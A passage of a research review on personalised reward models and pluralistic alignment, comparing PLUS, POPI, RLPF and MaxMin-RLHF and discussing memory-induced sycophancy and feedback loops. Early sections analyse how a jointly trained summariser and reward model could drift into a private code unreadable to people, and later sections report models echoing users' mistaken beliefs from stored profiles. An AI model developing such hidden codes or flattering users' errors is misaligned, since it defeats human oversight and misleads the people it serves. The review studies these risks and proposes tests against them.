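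Informativeness is the same in every row because it depends on the text and the choices, not on the reader. If the summariser swapped the meanings of its words and the reward model had learned the swap, their loss would be 0.33, the lowest possible. Any other model that took the words at face value would get the loss in the last row. So a low loss shows that the reward model trained with the summariser can use the summary, but not that a person or GPT-4o could.

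Freezing the generator makes it harder for a private code to develop, because the generator can't learn new meanings. But the summariser can still find phrases that happen to work on that one model, so its summaries may not be in ordinary language.

### What happened when POPI's models trained together

Chen and colleagues compared their method with iterative training, which trains the summariser and the generator in turn over several rounds. They used ELIX, a dataset of explanations for simulated users at five levels of education, from an elementary school child to an expert. The summariser and the generator were both versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters.

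| | Summariser first, then generator | Iterative training |
|---|---|---|
| Average summary length | 223 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Accuracy, original generator | 69.4% | 57.8% |
| Win rate, original generator | 52.5% | 17.0% |
| Accuracy, trained generator | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| Win rate, trained generator | 58.1% | 54.6% |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the summary shifts the generator towards the answer the user chose, so a generator with no summary scores 50% by definition. The win rate comes from GPT-4o, which receives the user's true level of education and compares the personalised answer with the generator's default one.

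Iterative training did about as well as the staged method when used with its own trained generator, but its summaries made the original generator's answers much worse than having no summary. Chen and colleagues conclude that training the models together removed the pressure to keep summaries brief and made them less portable.

The summaries averaged 2,047.95 tokens, just under 2,048, a common limit on how much text a model may produce. The paper doesn't mention a limit, but nearly every summary probably ran until the software cut it off, and might otherwise have been longer.

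The 17% win rate doesn't demonstrate a private code between the summariser and the reward model, because the same 1-billion-parameter Llama did almost as badly with long text that couldn't contain one. In a separate test on ELIX, its win rate was 19% with an untrained model's summaries, which averaged 536 tokens, and 27% with the user's raw history of 3,175 tokens. Llama may simply have written poor answers after reading a lot of text. Its 57.8% accuracy shows that it still extracted a little information from the iterative summaries. To separate the effect of length from that of wording, the researchers could repeat the iterative training with a firm limit of 223 tokens and give those summaries to the original generator.

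### How well the staged summaries transferred

For the portability tests, Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter summariser with the frozen generator and gave its summaries to eight other models: two from Mistral, three from Meta's Llama family, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini. None of the eight was trained further. The table shows their average win rate in per cent against their own default answers.

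| Dataset | Raw history | Untrained summary | POPI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX (level of explanation) | 63.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 |
| Review (tone and length of reviews) | 62.9 | 54.3 | 79.9 |
| Roleplay (detailed personas) | 43.0 | 47.6 | 52.6 |

On ELIX and Review, POPI's summaries improved every model's answers. They also beat summaries from an untrained Llama with 90 billion parameters, which had an average win rate of 64.0% on ELIX. But some strong models did as well or better with the raw history. On ELIX, DeepSeek-R1 won 79% of comparisons with the history and 71% with the summary, while Claude won 72% with the history and 70% with the summary. Results on Roleplay varied widely, and Claude's answers with the summary were clearly worse than its default answers, winning only 38% of comparisons.

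The printed ELIX summaries use ordinary words with their ordinary meanings. The one for a child specifies "child-centric language and simple definitions", and the one for an expert specifies technical jargon and a professional tone. They also repeat set phrases across users, so the summaries for a college student and an expert are nearly the same. Wu and colleagues noticed stock phrases in RLPF's summaries too, such as "I am always up for a good recommendation". Repetition like this shows that a summariser can drift towards stock phrases even when the model that reads its text never changes, though the phrases aren't a private code.

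One summary in the Roleplay data didn't describe the user at all. The hidden persona was a Romanian civil engineer interested in sustainability, but the summary was a first-person statement about how an assistant could answer questions on health, technology and travel. Chen and colleagues explain that when the reward gives little guidance, the KL penalty pulls the summariser back towards its starting model's usual output.

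### What the staged method gives up

A frozen generator can use only some of the information in a user's history. Training doesn't reward the summariser for keeping the rest, even if a trained generator could have used it. Chen and colleagues suspect this explains their results on AlignX, a large dataset of forum discussions. A generator trained on raw user information was more accurate than one trained on POPI's summaries in all four tests, by 2.1 to 3.5 points. In one test, accuracy was 74.6% with the raw information and 71.1% with the summaries, which reduced the average text about the user from 1,403 tokens to 152.

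Any summary would cause part of that loss. In the same four tests, a generator trained on summaries from an untrained summariser did worse than POPI. But when the user information was already condensed into 90 scores, the untrained summaries did as well as POPI's or slightly better. This would make sense if POPI's summariser had discarded something useful, though the differences were too small to be sure.

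Iterative training might recover the lost accuracy, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it on AlignX, and on ELIX it brought no improvement. They propose a constrained form of iterative training as future work.

### Why did PLUS summaries still help GPT-4o?

PLUS trains its summariser and reward model together, yet its summaries of users in the PRISM dataset helped GPT-4o predict people's choices and write answers that an automated judge preferred. The summariser therefore can't have switched entirely to a code that only the reward model could use.

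A partial code, in which only some of a summary's meaning is private to the summariser and the reward model, is harder to rule out. PRISM was a weak test for one, because training the summariser hardly improved accuracy there, so there was little gain for a code to explain. GPT-4o may also have benefited only from the summaries' general advice, without using any private meanings. Training the summariser helped much more on P2, but Nam and colleagues don't report giving those summaries to another model.

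Several differences might explain why PLUS's summaries stayed short and usable while those from POPI's iterative training did not:

- **Word limits.** PLUS's prompts set a number of words, and the summaries that Nam and colleagues print are short. POPI's prompts ask only for a "concise" summary.
- **KL penalties.** PLUS's coefficient was 0.01 or 0.001. POPI's was 0.0002 at most, but its rewards are on a different scale, so the comparison doesn't show which penalty was stricter.
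- **Training length.** Nam and colleagues suggest training for more than one pass through the data as a possible improvement, which implies that they used one. For P2, that is about 39 batches of 256 examples. POPI used batches of 8, so a single pass through 20,000 ELIX examples gives each model 2,500 updates.

The last difference may matter most, because the summariser and reward model would need many rounds of training to develop a shared code. If so, longer joint training could make PLUS both more accurate and less portable.

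The comparison is also only an analogy, because a reward model uses the summary to produce a score, while a generator continues from it. A long or oddly written summary can therefore directly affect the style of a generator's answers, but a reward model might be much less affected by the same text.

### Which remedies address which risk?

Nam and colleagues suggest freezing the summariser after one pass and continuing to train only the reward model. This gives the reward model a stable target and may raise accuracy. But it would not remove a private code, because the reward model would still learn whatever meanings words already had in the summariser's output. To keep words to their ordinary meanings, developers have to freeze the model that reads the summary, as POPI and RLPF do.

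PLUS's reward model has to learn from people's choices before developers can freeze it, so Nam and colleagues' other suggestion, a warm start, would help. In a warm start, the reward model first trains on summaries from the untrained summariser. These summaries use words in their normal sense, so the summariser's first rewards already reflect those meanings. The meanings can still drift if joint training follows. If developers freeze the reward model instead, they are applying POPI's method to PLUS, which would fill the gap in the ablation, but neither paper tests this combination.

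A stronger KL penalty mainly protects fluency. The tent sentence and the summary of the Romanian engineer both came from models trained with a KL penalty, and both were grammatical but wrong. The penalty also doesn't reliably control length. When Chen and colleagues varied its weight, the average ELIX summary was 198 tokens at the lowest setting, 53 at the middle one and 132 at the highest. A direct penalty on extra tokens, like RLPF's, has a more predictable effect on length.

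Training the summariser against several different reward models should reduce the reward it gains from a private code. If the reward is an average over four models and only one has learned that "balanced" means honest, the word adds a quarter of the reward it would add with that model alone, and it lowers the reward wherever its ordinary meaning leads the other three to wrong predictions. This works only if some of the models stay frozen, because models all trained on the same summaries could learn the same code. PLUS, POPI and RLPF each train against a single model, so the idea is untested in these systems. It would also multiply the compute needed to score each summary.

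Developers can also test the summaries on a model left out of training, as Wu and colleagues did with PaLM 2. PaLM 2 also predicted better with summaries from RLPF's trained summariser.

The same test on PLUS would need no new training. For the ablation, Nam and colleagues trained a reward model on P2 using only summaries from the untrained summariser, and it reached 59.9% accuracy. They could give that model the trained summariser's summaries instead. If its accuracy rose towards 69%, the trained summaries would be better descriptions in ordinary language. If it stayed near 60%, much of PLUS's gain would depend on how its two models had adapted to each other during training.

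## When should an assistant follow each user's preferences, and when should it not?

Even if a personalised reward model predicted every user's choices perfectly, developers would still have to decide which preferences an assistant should follow. One user might prefer short answers, while another prefers answers that repeat a medical mistake they already believe. The training data records both preferences the same way, as one answer chosen over another. Some tasks also need a single answer for everybody, even when users disagree.

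### Three ways to answer a divisive question

The table applies the three forms of pluralism from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* to the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?", for an imaginary population in which 30% of people say yes and 70% say no.

| Form | What the assistant answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Every reasonable view, with the reasons for it | Deciding which views are reasonable, without creating false balance |
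| Steerable | The view that follows from a given perspective, such as a Buddhist's or a cattle farmer's | Deciding which perspectives to allow, and avoiding stereotypes |
| Distributional | "Yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time | Choosing the population, whose harmful views the model will also repeat |

A reward model that takes a user summary as input supports steerable pluralism, using the summary instead of a named perspective. But the summariser infers the user's perspective from past choices, so the assistant may lean towards a view the user never asked it to take.

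Developers can also combine the forms. If a user's summary says they like to hear several viewpoints, the reward model should favour an Overton answer for them. Developers can train for such answers directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model. The distributional form mainly suits tasks such as simulating a survey, since someone who asks for advice gains little from an answer drawn at random from public opinion.

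### When everyone has to share one answer

A forum's moderation system has to keep or remove a post for all its readers, and a committee needs one text for a joint statement. Assistants also need a default for people about whom they have no information. An ordinary reward model settles such conflicts by Borda count, which can leave a minority with very little. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose to protect the group that fares worst. Their objective is to find the language model that maximises

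lowest value over all groups u of [average of r_u(prompt, answer)] − λ × KL(current model, starting model)

where r_u is a reward model for group u, and the second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training works as follows:

1. Developers choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. The system assigns each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's choices.
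3. It refits each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. It calculates the average reward that the language model currently earns from each group's reward model, and finds the lowest.
5. It updates the language model by PPO to raise that group's reward, then returns to step 4.

The system needs to know which choices came from the same person, but nobody has to label the groups.

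Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people like brisk answers and 20% like gentle ones, and that a third kind of answer opens kindly and then gives the facts briskly.

| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Gentle | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| Combined | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The brisk answer gives the highest average, while the combined answer is best under the max-min rule. Switching from the brisk answer to the combined one lowers the average by 0.10 but raises the minority's score by 0.7. An assistant that could personalise its answers would give everyone 1.0, so a shared compromise makes sense mainly where personalising is impossible or unwise.

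The max-min rule can also be very expensive. Suppose 99% of people value answer X at 1.0 and the other 1% value it at 0.1, while everybody values answer Y at 0.2. The rule picks Y, and the average falls from 0.99 to 0.20. The roadmap describes a family of welfare functions that lie between the two extremes:

welfare = (average of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where u is a person's value for the answer. The formula gives the ordinary average at α = 0 and approaches the lowest value as α grows. At α = 1, where the formula itself is undefined, the roadmap uses the geometric mean. That setting picks the combined answer in the first example and X in the second. No experiment can establish the right α, because it expresses how much a developer is willing to take from the majority to help the people who are worst off.

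A more technical problem is that the rule compares scores from different reward models with no common scale, so the group that appears worst off may not be. Developers would first have to rescale the scores, for instance with Poddar and colleagues' win probabilities.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method, MaxMin-RLHF, with GPT-2 on film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated users preferred positive text and 20% preferred short text. Ordinary RLHF produced text that was positive but too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This conflict was fairly easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups. If one group wanted long reviews and the other wanted short ones, both would have to settle for a length in between.

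A larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played users from three pairs of groups. For one pair, changing the ratio of group sizes from 1:1 to 10:1 lowered a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The table shows the percentage of the trained assistants' answers that beat the original model's, averaged over the three pairs.

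| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 55.2 | 52.9 |
| Single reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.0 | 45.4 |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. In that row, the second group gains about four points, which could easily be due to chance with only 50 test prompts. The results are stronger evidence that a single reward model neglects a small group than that the max-min rule is the best remedy.

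Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues don't fix the number of groups in advance. Their method keeps a pool of candidate reward functions and goes through the recorded choices in random order. At each choice, it drops the candidates that rank the pair wrongly, unless all of them do. Different orders favour different people's choices, so repeated selection produces a varied set. Developers can pick the candidate that best fits a new user, or use the set to check whether a shared assistant neglects anyone.

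### What people gain and risk from personalising

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) presents arguments for and against personalisation. Among the benefits, a personalised assistant can adjust to what a student already knows, to the law where the user lives or to a dialect that current models handle badly. It can also respect differences in values. When someone asked WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, what a wedding looks like, its answer favoured Western customs, whereas a personalised assistant need not assume that everyone shares them.

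Many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. If an assistant is very useful, people may depend on it too much, and if it seems to understand them, they may tell it more than they should. People whom the defaults serve badly may also have to do the most work to correct them. The paper also warns that society could become polarised if each person's assistant keeps repeating that person's outlook. It does not rank the risks by probability or severity, so it is more useful for identifying risks to check than for predicting what will happen.

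According to the paper, a system that infers traits from conversations is more likely to profile people and invade their privacy, while one that learns from explicit ratings is more likely to reinforce their existing preferences. PLUS may carry both risks, since it learns from explicit choices and writes an inferred profile.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three levels of control, where a lower level can't permit what a higher one forbids. The law is the highest level and forbids some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Each company then sets its own limits, so one might allow jokes that another bans. Users decide the rest, such as reading level and style.

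### A shared floor with personal rewards above it

This proposal suggests that, in practice, a shared standard should exclude some answers and the personal reward model should rank the rest. The standard has to treat different kinds of disagreement differently.

| Disagreement about | Example | What the user's preference should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Length, tone or reading level | The whole matter |
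| Contested values | Whether it is wrong to eat meat | Which view to explore first, but not whether others exist |
| Facts | Whether antibiotics cure colds | How to explain the answer, but not its content |
| Safety and harm to others | How to harass a neighbour | Nothing that would weaken the shared limit |

The roadmap offers a test for separating facts from contested values. It counts an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority from varied backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is merely reasonable if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees. The second half of each definition is open to abuse, because large numbers of people can be wrong about a fact.

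The assistant should pick the answer with the highest personal reward r(answer | z) among those that pass a shared check. This is safer than adding a personal score and a safety score. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the personal reward model gives 3.0 to an answer that agrees and 1.0 to an accurate one. A penalty of 1.5 for the false claim lowers the first score to 1.5, so the assistant still picks the answer that agrees. If the shared check removes that answer first, the assistant picks the accurate one, however strongly the user would prefer the other. The personal reward can still determine whether the accurate answer is brisk or gentle.

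The shared check shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs, but it may need facts about their circumstances. For example, a dose that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone with an allergy. A summary that mixes beliefs, tastes and circumstances in one paragraph makes it harder to give the check only the facts it needs, so developers might do better to store the three separately.

### Do profiles make assistants more agreeable?

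*PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting the user's stored beliefs or traits inappropriately pull an answer towards the user's own view when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. Two experiments measured this kind of effect, one with real users and one with simulated conversations. Both gave language models short descriptions of users, much as PLUS does when it passes its summaries to GPT-4o, but neither tested a personalised reward model.

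Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, during which they sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person was at fault. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time.

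The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context, and how many percentage points that rate changed when the model received a student's chats or a memory profile written from them.

| Model | No context | With the student's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
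| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results support this. Models that understood a student's personality better weren't significantly more sycophantic, and conversations unrelated to the student also raised the rate for some models, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama results are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude the 38% of students' chat histories that made the model produce nonsense.

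The results were different for echoing a user's politics. Students read short explanations of policies on ten subjects, such as abortion and taxes, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their own views. Giving a model the student's chats made no significant difference by itself. But when a model could guess a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched the student's views more closely than when it made no guess, by about 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. This could count as success under the roadmap's definition of steerable pluralism, but it would be a fault if the student wanted a fair account of the subject rather than their own side's view.

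In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested more direct conflicts between a user's beliefs and the right answer. For each of 598 questions on science, medicine and morality, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a relevant mistaken belief. They then asked a model the question, giving it either the full conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one.

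| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |

Mem0's notes on the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens, so a very short text can have a large effect. The questions came from a dataset that excluded controversial norms, so most people would agree on the answers. GPT-5.2 changed its answers here, while GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the students' profiles, perhaps because these notes contained a belief directly relevant to the question.

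Bensal and colleagues mainly blame how memory systems extract notes, keeping the user's mistake and dropping the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the conversation challenged the user instead of supporting them, the rate barely changed with Mem0 (from 43.7% to 42.1%) but fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Accurate notes instead corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong answers on morality.

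Including the assistant's side of the conversation and summarising the whole history both reduced sycophancy, so these results don't count against summaries in general. A PLUS summariser reads both sides, but it is rewarded only for predicting the user's choices. If a user tends to choose answers that agree with a mistake, a summary that records the mistake and leaves out the correction may earn the highest reward. People in *PRISM-X* rewarded sycophancy, among other traits, which suggests that such choices are common. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) is a better target because it tests whether an assistant can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires.

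### How a summary can change the choices that follow it

A deployed summary also affects the data the system uses to write the next one, because the summary shapes the answers the user reacts to, and the system treats those reactions as new evidence about the user.

Suppose someone likes reassuring and blunt answers almost equally, but a few early choices lead the system to estimate a 55% preference for reassurance. If training squares the odds, as it does when the penalty for moving from the starting model is fairly weak, the assistant then gives reassuring answers 60% of the time. If the system also counts every answer the user accepts without complaint as a preference, its next estimate is 60%, and later rounds raise it to 69%, 83% and 96%, even though the user's taste hasn't changed.

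Asking the user to choose between a reassuring answer and a blunt one would correct this error, because the choice would again show that they like both. But comparing two reassuring answers provides no evidence about whether the user likes bluntness. An assistant therefore needs to offer some answers that don't fit the summary, even though the user may like them less on average.

Comparisons can't correct a second kind of loop, in which the answers change the person. Someone who hears mostly reassurance may come to find blunt answers unpleasant, and their choices will then confirm the summary. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues point to recommender systems, where researchers have found that a person's taste can become more uniform over time. To detect this, developers could keep old summaries and ask users which version they want the assistant to follow.

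Errors can also enter a user's summary. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants confirm false claims about what they remember of a user. If an assistant confirms one, the claim becomes part of the conversation, and the next summary could repeat it as fact.

Nam and colleagues trained and tested PLUS on choices that people or simulated users had already made, so their experiments can't measure how strong these loops would be. Measuring it would take a study in which the same people use a personalised assistant for months while the system keeps updating their summaries.

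### Shared defaults also impose preferences

An assistant without personalisation still reflects some people's preferences more than others'. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues describe much of the earlier alignment work as a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because it typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few developers. The 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist, but warns that personalisation could lead to manipulation and filter bubbles.

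The roadmap offers some evidence that ordinary training narrows the range of views a model expresses. It compared models' answers to survey questions with the public's, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from US answers rose from 0.37 before alignment to 0.53 after, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. Nearly all the other models showed the same pattern. However, these are old models, and the survey questions were multiple choice.

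Shared models can also be sycophantic. Without any context, the five models in Jain and colleagues' experiment found no fault with the user in 30% to 73% of answers. Removing profiles would therefore remove only part of the sycophancy.

The argument for personalising is strong when it lets people choose the assistant's tone or hear a view that the default neglects, but weaker for facts and safety. If a shared model repeats a medical error, developers should correct it for everyone, and personalising would leave the error in place for users who prefer it. Outsiders can also examine a shared default more easily, because they can ask the question once and publish the answer everyone gets. To examine a personalised assistant, they would have to repeat the question with many user summaries.
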